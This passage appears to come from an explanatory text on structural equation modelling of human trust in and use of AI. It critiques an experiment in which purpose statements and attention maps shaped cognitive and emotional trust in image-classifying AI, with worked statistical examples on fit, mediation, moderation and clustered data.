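An explanation may change how much people trust an AI, and their trust may then change how much they use it. Maehigashi and colleagues estimated both steps at once with a structural equation model, a set of regressions, fitted together, that links measured variables and unobserved ones. They could record what was on the screen and how often people delegated to the AI or accepted its answers, but they had to infer trust.

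### Inferring trust from ratings

Nobody can observe the nurse's trust in the retina software. She can rate how secure she feels depending on it, but her rating also reflects how she interprets "secure" and whether she tends to give high ratings. Researchers therefore ask for several ratings and treat trust as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity they infer from measurements it should influence. The method is also common outside psychology. *Integrative Analysis of Immunological Data to Explore Chronic Immune T-Cell Activation*, a study of treated HIV patients, uses latent variables inferred from biomarkers, each an imperfect measurement of some underlying concept.

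The inference rests on correlations. Suppose many nurses rate how well "secure", "comfortable" and "content" fit the software. The correlation is .72 between "secure" and "comfortable", .63 between "secure" and "content", and .56 between "comfortable" and "content". If emotional trust is the only reason these ratings go together, each correlation is the product of two loadings, a loading being the correlation between one rating and the latent variable. The loading of "secure" is then

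√(.72 × .63 / .56) = .9,

and the other two are .8 and .7. Two ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because many pairs of loadings have the same product.

The measurement equation writes this out for all the ratings at once:

*y* = Λ*η* + *ε*.

Here *y* is the list of ratings, *η* (eta) is the list of latent variables, Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, and *ε* (epsilon) is whatever else affects each rating. For "secure", the equation is *y* = .9*η* + *ε*, so emotional trust accounts for .9², or 81%, of the variation in that rating.

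A simple average of the ratings would be easier to calculate, but measurement error would make its correlations with other variables look weaker. If 70% of the variation in the average came from trust and the rest was error, a true correlation of .50 between trust and use would show up as about .42. A latent variable corrects for this, but it captures whatever the ratings have in common, which may not be only trust. If some nurses give high marks on every word because they like the screen design, their liking becomes part of what the researchers call trust.

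### Cognitive and emotional trust

Maehigashi and colleagues used two latent variables, cognitive trust (believing the AI is competent) and emotional trust (feeling secure in depending on it). The nurse could have cognitive trust without emotional trust if she believes the software is nearly always right but feels uneasy about sending a patient home based on its output.

For cognitive trust, participants rated how well eight words fitted the AI, on a scale from 0 to 7. Four of the words are about reliability, such as "dependable", and four about competence, such as "skilled". They come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire about trust in robots. According to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024), the MDMT's developers began with 62 words from dictionaries, earlier research and other trust scales, and had online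 participants sort them.

*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested a 16-word version on 759 people. Each person read about a robot with a job, such as an airport security officer that completed its task 7 times out of 10, and rated it on all the words. They then read that its behaviour had changed, for example that it now succeeded 10 times out of 10, or only 4, and rated it again. Ratings on the eight words about reliability and capability moved together, as did ratings on the eight about ethics and sincerity. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the ratings on a scale agree, was .92 for both the reliability words and the capability words. With scales this consistent, the correction for measurement error is small, so a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .48 even with simple averages.

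The experiment gives less support to finer distinctions. Ratings on the reliability words, for example, also changed with evidence about other qualities. Ullman and Malle found the two larger sets of words notably similar too, and claimed only partial support for the idea that trust has several dimensions. Their participants had read just a few sentences about an imaginary robot, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure* objects that a scale tested this way may not work reliably when people deal with a real robot.

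Anyone repeating the work of Maehigashi's group will need to check which version of the scale to use, because the group cites the 2019 paper but its eight words match the second version. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists that second version in full. Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), the instruction sheet for the version the group cites, has "someone you can count on" in place of "dependable". The second version also has a moral half, with words such as "benevolent" and "has goodwill". Maehigashi's group left this half out, and the instruction sheet allows researchers to use only part of the scale.

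The three emotional words (secure, comfortable and content), rated from 1 to 7, come from an experiment by Komiak and Benbasat (2006) with two commercial shopping agents, programs that recommend products to suit a customer. They asked whether people intended to use such an agent as a decision aid or to let it act for them as a delegate. Cognitive trust raised emotional trust, and it affected the intention to delegate only through emotional trust. Emotional trust explained only part of cognitive trust's effect on the intention to use the agent as a decision aid, and belief in the agent's competence also had a direct effect on that intention.

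Delegating to a shopping agent resembles reliance, and using it as an aid resembles compliance. The result suggests that the nurse may need to feel secure before she hands the software a photograph she hasn't looked at, whereas believing the software is competent may be enough for her to accept a label she can check. But Komiak and Benbasat measured intentions rather than actual use. Researchers also usually say that a mediator carries the "whole" effect when they can't detect any remaining effect, so a small one may still have existed.

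### From explanations to trust to use

The second half of the model is the structural equation, which links the variables to each other:

*η* = B*η* + Γ*x* + *ζ*.

This time *η* includes use as well as the two kinds of trust. *x* lists the variables the researchers set or recorded, such as whether a purpose statement was on the screen (1 for yes, 0 for no). Γ (gamma) contains the effects of *x* on *η*, and B contains the effects of the variables in *η* on one another. The last term, *ζ* (zeta), is everything the model leaves out. Some versions, such as the one in *Analysis of students' positive emotions around the green space*, allow the causes to be latent too.

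Written out with invented numbers, a simple version for the retina clinic looks like this:

- cognitive trust = .20 × purpose statement + error
- emotional trust = .60 × cognitive trust + error
- use = −.15 × cognitive trust + .40 × emotional trust + error

The .20 is in Γ and the other three numbers are in B. All four are standardised path coefficients, so every variable is measured in units of its own standard deviation. A nurse who is one standard deviation higher in cognitive trust is, on average, .60 standard deviations higher in emotional trust. The −.15 means that, among nurses who feel equally secure, those who think the software more competent use it slightly less.

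The statement can affect use only through trust in this model, and there are two routes. To get the effect along a route, multiply its coefficients:

- through cognitive trust alone: .20 × (−.15) = −.030
- through cognitive and then emotional trust: .20 × .60 × .40 = +.048

The total indirect effect is tiny, at +.018. If half the nurses see the statement, the 0-or-1 variable recording who sees it has a standard deviation of .5, so going from no statement to a statement is a change of two standard deviations. Cognitive trust then rises by .40 standard deviations, which researchers would notice, but use rises by only .036. If delegation rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the statement raises the delegation rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

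So an explanation can raise trust but hardly change use, even when every path in between is sizeable. If the value were −.24 instead of −.15, the two routes would cancel exactly. A significant path from purpose to trust is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the purpose statement changes what people do.

A real statement could also affect use directly. The nurse might read that the software is for patients with diabetes and stop delegating other patients' photographs to it, even though her trust in it hasn't changed. To capture this, the researchers would have to add a direct path from the statement to use. The total effect would then be the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

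An estimate as small as .018 could be due to chance. Researchers often check this by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of new samples at random from their participants, allowing repeats, and fit the model to each one. If the middle 95% of the resulting indirect effects includes zero, they can't tell whether the true effect is positive or negative.

### What good fit shows

Once researchers have drawn the paths, a program chooses the coefficients that bring the correlations implied by the model as close as possible to the observed ones. A statistic called chi-square (χ²) measures the mismatch that remains. If the model is right, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom (*df*), which is the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the program had to estimate. Three common indices of fit are:

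- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which none of the variables are related. It equals 1 − (χ² − *df*)/(χ²₀ − *df*₀), where the zeros mark the baseline's values. Researchers usually want at least .90 or .95.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √[(χ² − *df*)/(*df*(*N* − 1))], where *N* is the sample size. It spreads the mismatch over the degrees of freedom, so a model gets no credit merely for having more paths. Values under about .06 or .08 count as good.
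- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies. The usual limit is .08.

For example, if a model fitted to data from 251 people has a χ² of 150 on 100 degrees of freedom, and the baseline model has a χ² of 2,120 on 120, the CFI is 1 − 50/2,000 = .975 and the RMSEA is √(50/25,000), or about .045. Most researchers would accept this model.

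Different models can fit the same data equally well, because different arrows can imply the same correlations. In the retina clinic example, the purpose statement has a correlation of .20 with cognitive trust and .12 with emotional trust, and the two kinds of trust have a correlation of .60. In one model, cognitive trust affects emotional trust, and the statement can also affect emotional trust directly, though that direct effect is estimated as zero. If the arrow between the two kinds of trust is reversed, so that feeling secure makes people think the software competent, the model fits these correlations equally well.

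| Path | Belief leads to feeling | Feeling leads to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to cognitive trust | .20 | .13 |
| Purpose to emotional trust | 0 | .12 |
| From one kind of trust to the other | .60 | .58 |

Both versions reproduce the three correlations exactly, so every fit index is the same for both. They differ in how the statement affects trust. In one, the statement makes people feel more secure only by persuading them that the software is competent. In the other, it raises both kinds of trust directly, by about the same amount, and feeling secure then adds to people's belief that the software is competent. Maehigashi and colleagues support the arrow from belief to feeling by citing Komiak and Benbasat's findings, which are a reason to prefer it, but they added the arrow only after their first models fitted badly.

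Random assignment settles the direction of some effects. If researchers randomly choose which nurses see the purpose statement, trust can't have determined who saw it, and a difference in trust between the two groups is good evidence that the statement had an effect. But researchers don't randomly assign trust. Nurses may use the software more because they trust it, they may trust it because they have used it and seen it do well, or a heavy workload may affect both. A model with an arrow from trust to use can fit the data well in all three cases.

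### Mediators and moderators

Trust is a possible mediator in such a model, since the purpose statement may change trust and trust may change use. Task difficulty can't be a mediator here, because the statement doesn't change how blurry the photographs are. It may be a moderator, which changes the size or sign of an effect. For example, the path from purpose to cognitive trust might be .20 with sharp photographs and −.20 with blurred ones. A single model fitted to all the photographs would then show a path near zero, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the statement had no effect.

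A multi-group model tests for moderation. The researchers fit the same model twice to two groups, such as nurses with sharp photographs and nurses with blurred ones. They let the path from purpose to cognitive trust differ between the groups in the first fit, then force it to be equal in the second. The second fit can never be better, so they check how much worse it is. For one forced path, an increase in χ² of more than 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If χ² rises by 6.5, from 210.0 to 216.5, they can conclude that difficulty changes the effect of the purpose statement on trust.

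Before comparing paths between the groups, the researchers should check that the loadings are about equal in both. Otherwise, "trust" may mean different things in each group. For instance, nurses who see sharp photographs might call the software predictable because it is always right, while those who see blurred ones might call it predictable because it always makes the same mistake. To compare the paths, the researchers should constrain the raw coefficients to be equal across groups, since a standardised coefficient depends on how much the variables vary within its own group.

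Checking which paths are significant in each group is no substitute for testing whether the paths differ between groups. Suppose the path is .20 with sharp photographs and .10 with blurred ones, each with a standard error of .08. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is .10 with a standard error of about .11, so the data are quite compatible with no moderation.

Researchers need four groups to compare reliance with compliance on an easy and a hard task. They can force the path from purpose to trust to be equal for reliance and compliance on the easy task, then do the same on the hard one. To test whether difficulty changes the gap between the reliance and compliance paths, they let all four paths vary, then force the gap to be the same on both tasks and check whether the model fits worse.

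### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

Researchers can usefully estimate the path from trust to use only if they measure the two separately, which they often don't. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, suggest that this may be one reason for the mixed evidence on whether explanations raise trust. They compare two experiments that measured trust differently. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and measured trust as the share of its predictions that people followed. Heat maps and similar examples raised that share. Cheng and colleagues gave people different interfaces to an algorithm for university admissions, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Showing the algorithm's inner workings improved people's understanding but left their trust unchanged. These results need not conflict, since the first experiment measured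 behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

Scharowski and colleagues want researchers to use "trust" only for the attitude and to measure it with questionnaires. They use "reliance" for behaviour that follows the system's advice, which is closer to compliance in the newer sense. For numerical answers, they suggest measuring weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates a price at 100, sees the AI's estimate of 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of advice of .5.

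A researcher who measures only trust or only use may draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A researcher with only the ratings would have predicted a difference in use. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both and testing a model of how they are related, which researchers can do with a structural equation model.

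Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, fitted such a model to a survey of 345 university-educated adults who already used systems of this kind. Four beliefs predicted trust:

| Belief about the system | Path to trust |
|---|---|
| It will improve my performance | .41 |
| It is reliable | .32 |
| It responds promptly and helpfully | .28 |
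| It takes little effort to use | .19 |

Trust in turn predicted people's intention to rely on the system, with a path coefficient of .71. The model fitted well (CFI .94, RMSEA .045, SRMR .041). Rehman calls the trust variable "affective" but defines it as both belief and feeling, so the model can't separate cognitive from emotional trust the way Komiak and Benbasat did.

Trust was the only direct predictor of intention in that model, so the standardised path of .71 is just the correlation between the two variables, which was also .71. In a further analysis, Rehman let the four beliefs affect intention directly as well, and concluded that between 42% and 46% of each belief's effect went through trust. These shares are doubtful. Each indirect effect should be a belief's path to trust multiplied by the same path from trust to intention, so dividing the indirect effects by the paths to trust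 should give the same value each time. Instead, it gives values from .51 to .74, which is too wide a range for rounding to explain, though Rehman may have estimated the effects in separate models.

Respondents rated trust and intention in the same questionnaire, on the same five-point scale. People who tend to agree with statements will score high on both, which inflates the correlation. Rehman ran two statistical checks for this and found little sign of it, but acknowledges that a survey at a single moment can't establish cause and that the answers may be biased. The intention questions asked whether people meant to depend on such systems in future. Rehman did not observe anyone using one, so the .71 does not estimate how strongly trust affects delegation or the acceptance of an answer.

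## What did the experiment on purpose statements and attention maps find?

Maehigashi and colleagues recorded how people used an AI and how much they trusted it, whereas Rehman asked people what they intended to do. In one experiment, they varied the purpose statement, the attention map, the type of use and the task, then fitted structural equation models to the results. Maehigashi and colleagues presented the work as a poster with a full paper at the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 conference in Sydney. They also released a preprint that differs from the conference paper in a few details.

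### What the researchers expected

Their starting model had two steps. The purpose statement and the attention map affect cognitive and emotional trust, and both kinds of trust affect how much people use the AI. They made three predictions, all about the effects of explanations on trust:

- Displaying the AI's purpose raises both kinds of trust.
- Displaying an attention map has no effect on either kind of trust.
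- Maps that are easier to interpret raise both kinds of trust more.

The prediction about purpose is based on the theory-of-mind argument. The conference paper supports the prediction that merely displaying a map has no effect by citing evidence that people struggle to work out from a heat map alone how an AI recognises an image. In the preprint, Maehigashi and colleagues omit this reason and base both predictions about maps on studies that link interpretable attention with trustworthy AI.

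None of the predictions distinguishes reliance from compliance, or an easy task from a hard one. The differences the researchers emphasise in their conclusions are therefore patterns they found in the data without having predicted them.

### Making clear and confusing maps

In one task, participants judged whether a woman's body was normal or obese. The pictures came from a database of computer-generated bodies made for research on body image. In the other, they judged from a picture of a face whether the person was awake or drowsy. The researchers wanted realistic healthcare problems that people without medical knowledge could attempt.

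The researchers trained two image classifiers for each task, one meant to give maps that people could interpret and one meant to give confusing maps. They made all the maps with Grad-CAM. For bodies, they used a small network and took the maps from its second convolutional layer, whose feature maps are grids of 23 by 23 cells. Each cell spans about 7 pixels of a picture 160 pixels wide. For faces, they used Inception-ResNet, a much larger network that is common in face recognition.

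The researchers had noticed that their networks tended to use marginal details of the pictures. To get clear maps, they removed the backgrounds before training, so the network could use only the body or face. For the clear-map network for faces, they also started with a network already trained on a large collection of faces, then trained it on drowsiness.

The confusing maps therefore came from different networks than the clear ones, not from scrambling the clear maps. These networks used different parts of the picture and gave their own answers. A map that highlighted the wall behind someone's head may have accurately shown what its network used, and a participant who trusted the AI less after seeing it would have had a good reason.

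### Checking the maps and the tasks

Before the main experiment, the researchers checked that people found the clear maps easier to interpret. They recruited 200 people through a Yahoo! Japan crowdsourcing service and dropped 71 who failed an attention check. The remaining 129 people, 88 men and 41 women, had an average age of 47. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect.

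Each person saw 100 maps from one of the four networks, shown next to the original pictures. For every map, they rated how well they could interpret how the AI had made its judgement, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and then judged the picture themselves. The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated maps from each clear-map network and the 50 lowest-rated maps from each confusing-map network.

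They compared the four groups with an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than expected from the variation between individuals. The test produces an *F* value. For these comparisons, *F*/(*F* + 125) gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a comparison accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The 125 is the number of people minus the number of groups.

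| Comparison | *F* | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of clear and confusing maps of bodies | 9.82 | .07 |
| Ratings of clear and confusing maps of faces | 41.75 | .25 |
| Whether the gap in ratings differs between bodies and faces | 6.13 | .05 |
| People's accuracy on bodies and on faces | 431.17 | .78 |

People rated the clear maps higher in both tasks, but the gap was larger for faces. The main experiment was therefore more likely to detect an effect of interpretability in the drowsiness task, regardless of that task's difficulty.

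People were also far more accurate at judging bodies than faces, so the researchers treat obesity screening as the easy task and drowsiness detection as the hard one. This accuracy only roughly measures how well people do without help, because they could see an attention map, though not the AI's answer.

People were more accurate than the AI in both tasks and with both kinds of map. The maps don't explain this, since, as Müller points out, people also outperformed the AI when they had the confusing maps. She suggests that map quality affects people's accuracy only weakly, and that larger influences, such as the type of picture, can hide this effect.

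Because people outperformed the AI, participants in the main experiment had little to gain from using it often.

### The main experiment

The researchers recruited 250 people for the main experiment and randomly assigned each to one of 24 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). The versions differed in the task (bodies or faces), the type of use (reliance or compliance), whether there was a purpose statement, and the attention maps (clear, confusing or none).

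Everyone saw 50 pictures in random order, each for five seconds. What happened next depended on the type of use:

- In the reliance version, the participant chose whether she or the AI would judge the picture, and saw the AI's answer and any map only if she chose the AI.
- In the compliance version, the AI's answer and any map appeared straight away, and she accepted or rejected the answer.

The AI answered as accurately as the networks had when the researchers made the maps. In the versions without maps, participants got answers from either the clear-map or the confusing-map network, chosen at random. The researchers describe no step in which participants learned whether an answer was correct.

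When there was a purpose statement, it stayed on the screen throughout. It described the AI as screening for obesity or detecting fatigue, in both cases for healthcare counselling.

In the instructions, the researchers asked participants to get as many pictures right as they could and described the AI as learning from their answers and becoming smarter. They added this description to make the AI seem more realistic, and later used it to explain one of their oddest results.

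After every ten pictures, participants rated the AI on the eight words for cognitive trust and the three for emotional trust. They could also tick a box to say that a cognitive word didn't apply to the AI. The researchers dropped 20 people who failed the attention check and 21 who had ticked the box for all eight words at once. That left 209 people (155 men and 54 women, with an average age of 49), or about nine per version.

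### From ratings to path models

The researchers fitted four structural equation models, one for each combination of task and type of use. They divided each person's data into five blocks of ten pictures and treated each block as a separate case. Each case had these values:

- the share of the ten pictures that the person delegated to the AI, or the share of its answers that she accepted
- whether she saw a purpose statement (1 or 0)
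- whether her version included maps (1 or 0)
- the average interpretability score, from the earlier ratings, of the maps displayed in that block, or 0 if her version had no maps
- her 11 trust ratings

The conference paper and the preprint differ on how the researchers handled data from another 12 people, who had ticked "does not fit" at least once. According to the conference paper, the researchers removed all of these people's data. The preprint's wording suggests that they removed only the affected blocks. The totals support the preprint. The 209 participants produced 1,045 blocks, and the four models together use 1,032. Removing all the data from 12 people would have left only 985.

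| | Reliance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity screening (easy) | 249 blocks | 274 blocks |
| Drowsiness detection (hard) | 250 blocks | 259 blocks |

With five blocks per person, each model describes only about 50 to 55 people.

The starting model didn't fit the data well for any of the four combinations, so the researchers added a path from cognitive to emotional trust, following Komiak and Benbasat's work on shopping agents. They also added the AI's accuracy in each block as an influence on both kinds of trust. The revised models met the usual criteria for good fit.

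Because of the added path, any effect the researchers report on emotional trust is a direct effect, separate from any effect through cognitive trust.

### How the explanations affected trust

This table gives the direction of each significant effect that the researchers describe.

| | Easy task, reliance | Easy task, compliance | Hard task, reliance | Hard task, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
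| Purpose statement | None | Cognitive trust up | Cognitive trust down | None |
| Displaying a map | Unclear | None | Unclear | Both kinds of trust down |
| More interpretable maps | Unclear | None | Unclear | Both kinds of trust up |

The "unclear" entries are there because the paper is inconsistent about which task showed an effect of maps under reliance.

### Why would a purpose statement raise trust in one case and lower it in another?

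The purpose statement had the predicted effect in only one of the four models, and only on cognitive trust. In the model for reliance in the hard task, it had the opposite effect. It had no direct effect on emotional trust in any model.

Maehigashi and colleagues attribute this partly to participants being able to see more of the AI's performance under compliance than under reliance. They also assume that people can judge an AI's reliability more easily when the task is easy.

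That assumption is plausible even though participants got no feedback, because they could still notice when the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a participant is right on 95% of bodies, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy drops from 60% to 50%, she disagrees with it on 50 pictures out of 100 instead of 41. Another participant is right on only 65% of faces. The same drop in the AI's accuracy raises his disagreements from 47 to 50, which he would hardly notice. (The figures are invented.)

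So participants who judged the AI's answers on the easy task could best see how well it performed, which may be why they accepted its stated purpose. Those who chose whether to delegate on the hard task were least able to see this, and may have come to doubt that purpose. The researchers don't discuss the two combinations in which the statement had no effect. Those would fit the explanation if people who can only partly see how well the AI performs end up somewhere between acceptance and doubt.

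However, a good view of the AI's performance should have shown participants that it was less accurate than they were, and it's not obvious why this would make them more receptive to a statement of its purpose. The explanation works better if the effect comes from having access to the information, as in Kayande and colleagues' finding, rather than from what the information reveals.

The wording of the purpose statements may also have contributed. In the easy task, participants judged obesity, and the AI's stated purpose was to screen for obesity. In the hard task, they judged drowsiness, but the stated purpose was to detect fatigue, which requires a further inference from a drowsy face. People may have found that purpose less convincing regardless of the task's difficulty.

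### When did maps affect trust?

The results for maps were clearest for compliance in the hard task. Displaying a map lowered both cognitive and emotional trust, while higher interpretability scores raised both. These findings are compatible because they describe two parts of the same effect.

Every map had an interpretability score, so a participant who saw maps got both parts. Imagine that displaying a map lowers trust by 1.2 points on the rating scale and that each point of interpretability raises it by 0.4. Compared with having no map, the total effect is then

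−1.2 + 0.4 × interpretability score.

A map with a score of 2 lowers trust by 0.4 points, a score of 3 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 4 raises it by 0.4. (These figures are also invented.) The −1.2 by itself would be the effect of a map with a score of zero, which was impossible because the scale began at 1. For the harder task, the safer reading is that heat maps somewhat lowered trust in the AI unless people could make enough sense of them. The researchers conclude more broadly that "just displaying" the maps lowered trust.

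The researchers give a similar explanation. They cite research showing that people look for a justification when an AI gives them a decision. In the easy task, participants could judge the AI's answers themselves and may have paid little attention to the maps. In the hard task, they needed a justification more, so they looked at the maps more closely, and those who got confusing maps may have lost a lot of trust. The researchers compare this with earlier work by Goodwin and colleagues, in which people distrusted forecasting advice when they could see no rationale for it.

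This explanation fits compliance better than reliance, because a participant who delegates a picture does so before the map appears.

The paper contains conflicting statements about reliance. In the list of results, the researchers write that displaying a map lowered emotional trust in the easy task and that more interpretable maps raised it. But they count their prediction that displaying a map has no effect as supported in that same model. They also call their prediction about interpretability partly supported for reliance in the hard task, though they list no such effect there. In the discussion, they explain why interpretability had no effect in the easy task, and in the abstract they report effects of maps only in the hard task.

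Most likely, the list of results names the wrong task and the effects under reliance belong to drowsiness detection. This would fit the abstract, the discussion and the verdict on interpretability. It would also explain why the researchers write that interpretability "especially increased emotional trust" in the hard task, since emotional trust would have risen under both types of use and cognitive trust under only one.

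It wouldn't resolve everything, because the researchers also report that, under reliance in the hard task, the results supported the prediction that displaying a map has no effect. That can't be right if displaying a map lowered emotional trust there. The preprint contains the same conflicting sentences, so the text of neither version settles the matter. The paper's path diagram shows the significant coefficients, and anyone citing this result should check it there.

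Whichever task it was, the researchers report no effect of attention maps on cognitive trust under reliance. Clear maps may have made participants feel more secure about handing pictures to the AI without making them think it was more competent.

Maehigashi and colleagues suggest a separate possible explanation for the effect on emotional trust. Earlier research found that people feel more trust in machines that seem human, and the clear maps in the drowsiness task may have made the AI seem to behave like a person. Someone judging whether a driver is drowsy would look at the driver's eyes, so a map that highlights the eyes might suggest that the AI does the same. The researchers measured how well people could interpret the maps, but they did not measure how human the AI seemed.

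### Did more trust lead to more use?

In the hard task, participants with higher cognitive trust relied on the AI less and complied with it less.

The researchers suggest that this result arose because participants were told the AI would learn from their answers. People who thought the AI competent may have wanted to help it become smarter, so they gave it more of their own answers. This makes some sense for reliance, because a participant who delegates a picture gives no answer of her own. It makes less sense for compliance, because accepting the AI's answer seems to teach it as much as rejecting it does. A participant who rejected an answer she believed was right would even have taught the AI something false.

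The negative path is a comparison between people with the same level of emotional trust, so people who thought the AI more competent didn't necessarily use it less overall.

Still, the negative path makes it hard to say how the explanations affected people's behaviour. Reliance in the hard task is one example. The purpose statement lowered cognitive trust, and lower cognitive trust went with more delegation, so the statement should have increased delegation by this route. But it may have reduced delegation by another route, if people who thought the AI less competent also felt less secure and so kept more pictures for themselves. The researchers don't conclude which route had the larger effect, or whether people who saw the statement delegated more pictures than people who didn't.

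The same problem arises with the maps' effect on compliance in the hard task. Clear maps raised cognitive trust, which was associated with accepting fewer of the AI's answers. They also directly raised emotional trust, which may have led people to accept more. A designer who wanted people to accept more of the AI's answers on a hard task couldn't tell from these results whether clearer maps would help.

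## How far do that experiment's data support its conclusions?

Maehigashi and colleagues randomly assigned the purpose statements and the maps, so if trust in the AI differed between people who saw a statement and those who didn't by more than chance can explain, the statement is the likely cause. It is less certain that the differences exceed chance, or that they depend on the task and the type of use.

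The exclusions may have made the randomly assigned groups slightly less comparable. The researchers dropped 21 people (9% of those who passed the attention check) who, after seeing the statement or the maps, ticked that none of the cognitive words fitted the AI. If a purpose statement makes "competent" seem a more sensible word for a program, more people would have been dropped from the group without one. Excluding them was reasonable because their ratings were unusable, but a count of exclusions in each version would show whether this is a problem.

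### How many people are behind each result?

The sample sizes of 249 to 274 are counts of ten-picture blocks, and each model uses data from only about 50 people. Someone who trusts the AI after ten pictures probably still trusts it after twenty, so one person's five blocks provide overlapping information. Each person also had the purpose statement in all five blocks or in none, so the five blocks are closer to one test of the statement than to five.

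The usual way to allow for this is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of measurements per person and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between measurements from the same person. In *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, the plan for a trial of therapy for anxious children, the researchers expected four measurements per child and a correlation of .5. Their design effect was 2.5, so they multiplied the required sample size by 2.5.

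Maehigashi's group does not report the correlation between a person's blocks. If it was .8, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × .8 = 4.2, and the 249 blocks would provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, as *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains, so the correct ones would be about twice as large as those from an analysis that treated the blocks as independent. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations. None of these figures comes from the group's paper.

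| Correlation between a person's blocks | Design effect | Independent blocks that 249 are worth | Real false-positive rate at the 5% level, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 249 | 5% |
| .2 | 1.8 | 138 | 14% |
| .5 | 3.0 | 83 | 26% |
| .8 | 4.2 | 59 | 34% |

The researchers used "robust maximum likelihood estimation" in a program called lavaan, but this method does not correct for the problem by itself. Stata's *Robust and clustered standard errors*, the manual for a similar program, explains that robust standard errors still assume independent observations and that clustered data require a separate option. In lavaan, according to *Fitting Path Models with Multilevel Data*, users get the correction by naming the variable that identifies the clusters, here the participants. The researchers don't mention doing this, though they may have.

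The correction can greatly increase the standard error. In *Analyzing Clustered Data*, Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016) measured many neurons from each mouse to compare neuron size between mice that had received fatty acids and mice that had not. When they treated every neuron as independent, the difference was 3.15 units with a standard error of 1.90 (p = .099). When they averaged the neurons within each mouse and weighted the averages, the difference was still 3.15, but its standard error was 4.73 (p = .527).

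The four models in the AI experiment contain 24 paths from an explanation to trust (three explanation variables, two kinds of trust and four models), and the researchers report that eight were significant. With correct standard errors and no real effects, chance would produce about one significant path. But if the correlation within people was .8 and the researchers didn't correct for it, chance would produce about eight (34%). The results aren't necessarily due to chance, because the correlation may be lower and some paths may be far past the threshold, but a path that only just reached significance is weak evidence.

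The researchers also report statistical power of .96 to .98, but these figures are for tests of whether a whole model fits exactly, with the number of blocks as the sample size. They do not measure the chance of detecting an effect of the purpose statement. In each model, about 25 people saw the statement and about 25 did not. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

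Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, describe two remedies for data of this kind. Researchers can average each person's measurements, or they can fit a multilevel model, which keeps variation between people apart from variation within them. Aarts and her co-authors prefer the second because it uses more of the information. Correcting the standard errors alone may not be enough with so few people. In the simulations in *Does Cluster-Robust Estimation Provide Within-Study Effects?*, corrected standard errors were still too small in most conditions, and the problem was worse with fewer clusters. (The clusters there were whole studies, so the result may not carry over exactly.)

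### Changing the model after seeing the data

The researchers added the AI's accuracy and the path from cognitive to emotional trust only after their starting models fitted poorly. Cribbie (2000) warns that such changes are driven by the data and provide no substantive evidence that the model is valid. The risk of a wrong decision depends on how many changes researchers make.

These changes are easier to defend than most. The researchers made the same ones in all four models and took the first from earlier research, and their assumption that an AI's accuracy affects trust in it is almost certainly right. The starting models may also have fit better than they appeared to, because ignoring the clusters created by repeated measurements inflates chi-square, the measure of misfit, as well as shrinking standard errors. The revised model still needs to be tested on new participants.

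The added path also changed what the researchers were testing, because the path from the purpose statement to emotional trust now excludes any effect through cognitive trust. When participants judged the AI's answers on the easy task, the statement may have raised emotional trust by raising cognitive trust. The prediction that it would raise both kinds of trust may have been right, although the researchers call it only partially supported.

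### Does the effect of purpose depend on the task or on the type of use?

The researchers conclude that it depends on both. They fitted the four models separately and compared which paths were significant, but report no multi-group test of whether the paths differ.

Such comparisons can mislead even when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, considers two identical experiments, one with p = 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, and one with p = 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. Their results differ by only 1.08 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

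The researchers' case is stronger for the purpose statement, whose effect on cognitive trust was significantly positive for compliance on the easy task and significantly negative for reliance on the hard one. When two independent estimates are significant in opposite directions, their difference is always significant too. So the statement worked differently in these two cases if the standard errors are right, but that no longer follows if they should be twice as large.

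But the two cases differ in both the task and the type of use. To find out which difference matters, we need the sizes of the other two paths, and the text of the paper reports only that they were not significant. The table gives three invented sets of paths from the statement to cognitive trust. With a standard error of .08 for every path, all three sets have the pattern of significance that the researchers found.

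| | Both matter | Mainly the task matters | Mainly the type of use matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, compliance | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| Easy task, reliance | 0 | .15 | −.15 |
| Hard task, compliance | 0 | −.15 | .15 |
| Hard task, reliance | −.20 | −.20 | −.20 |

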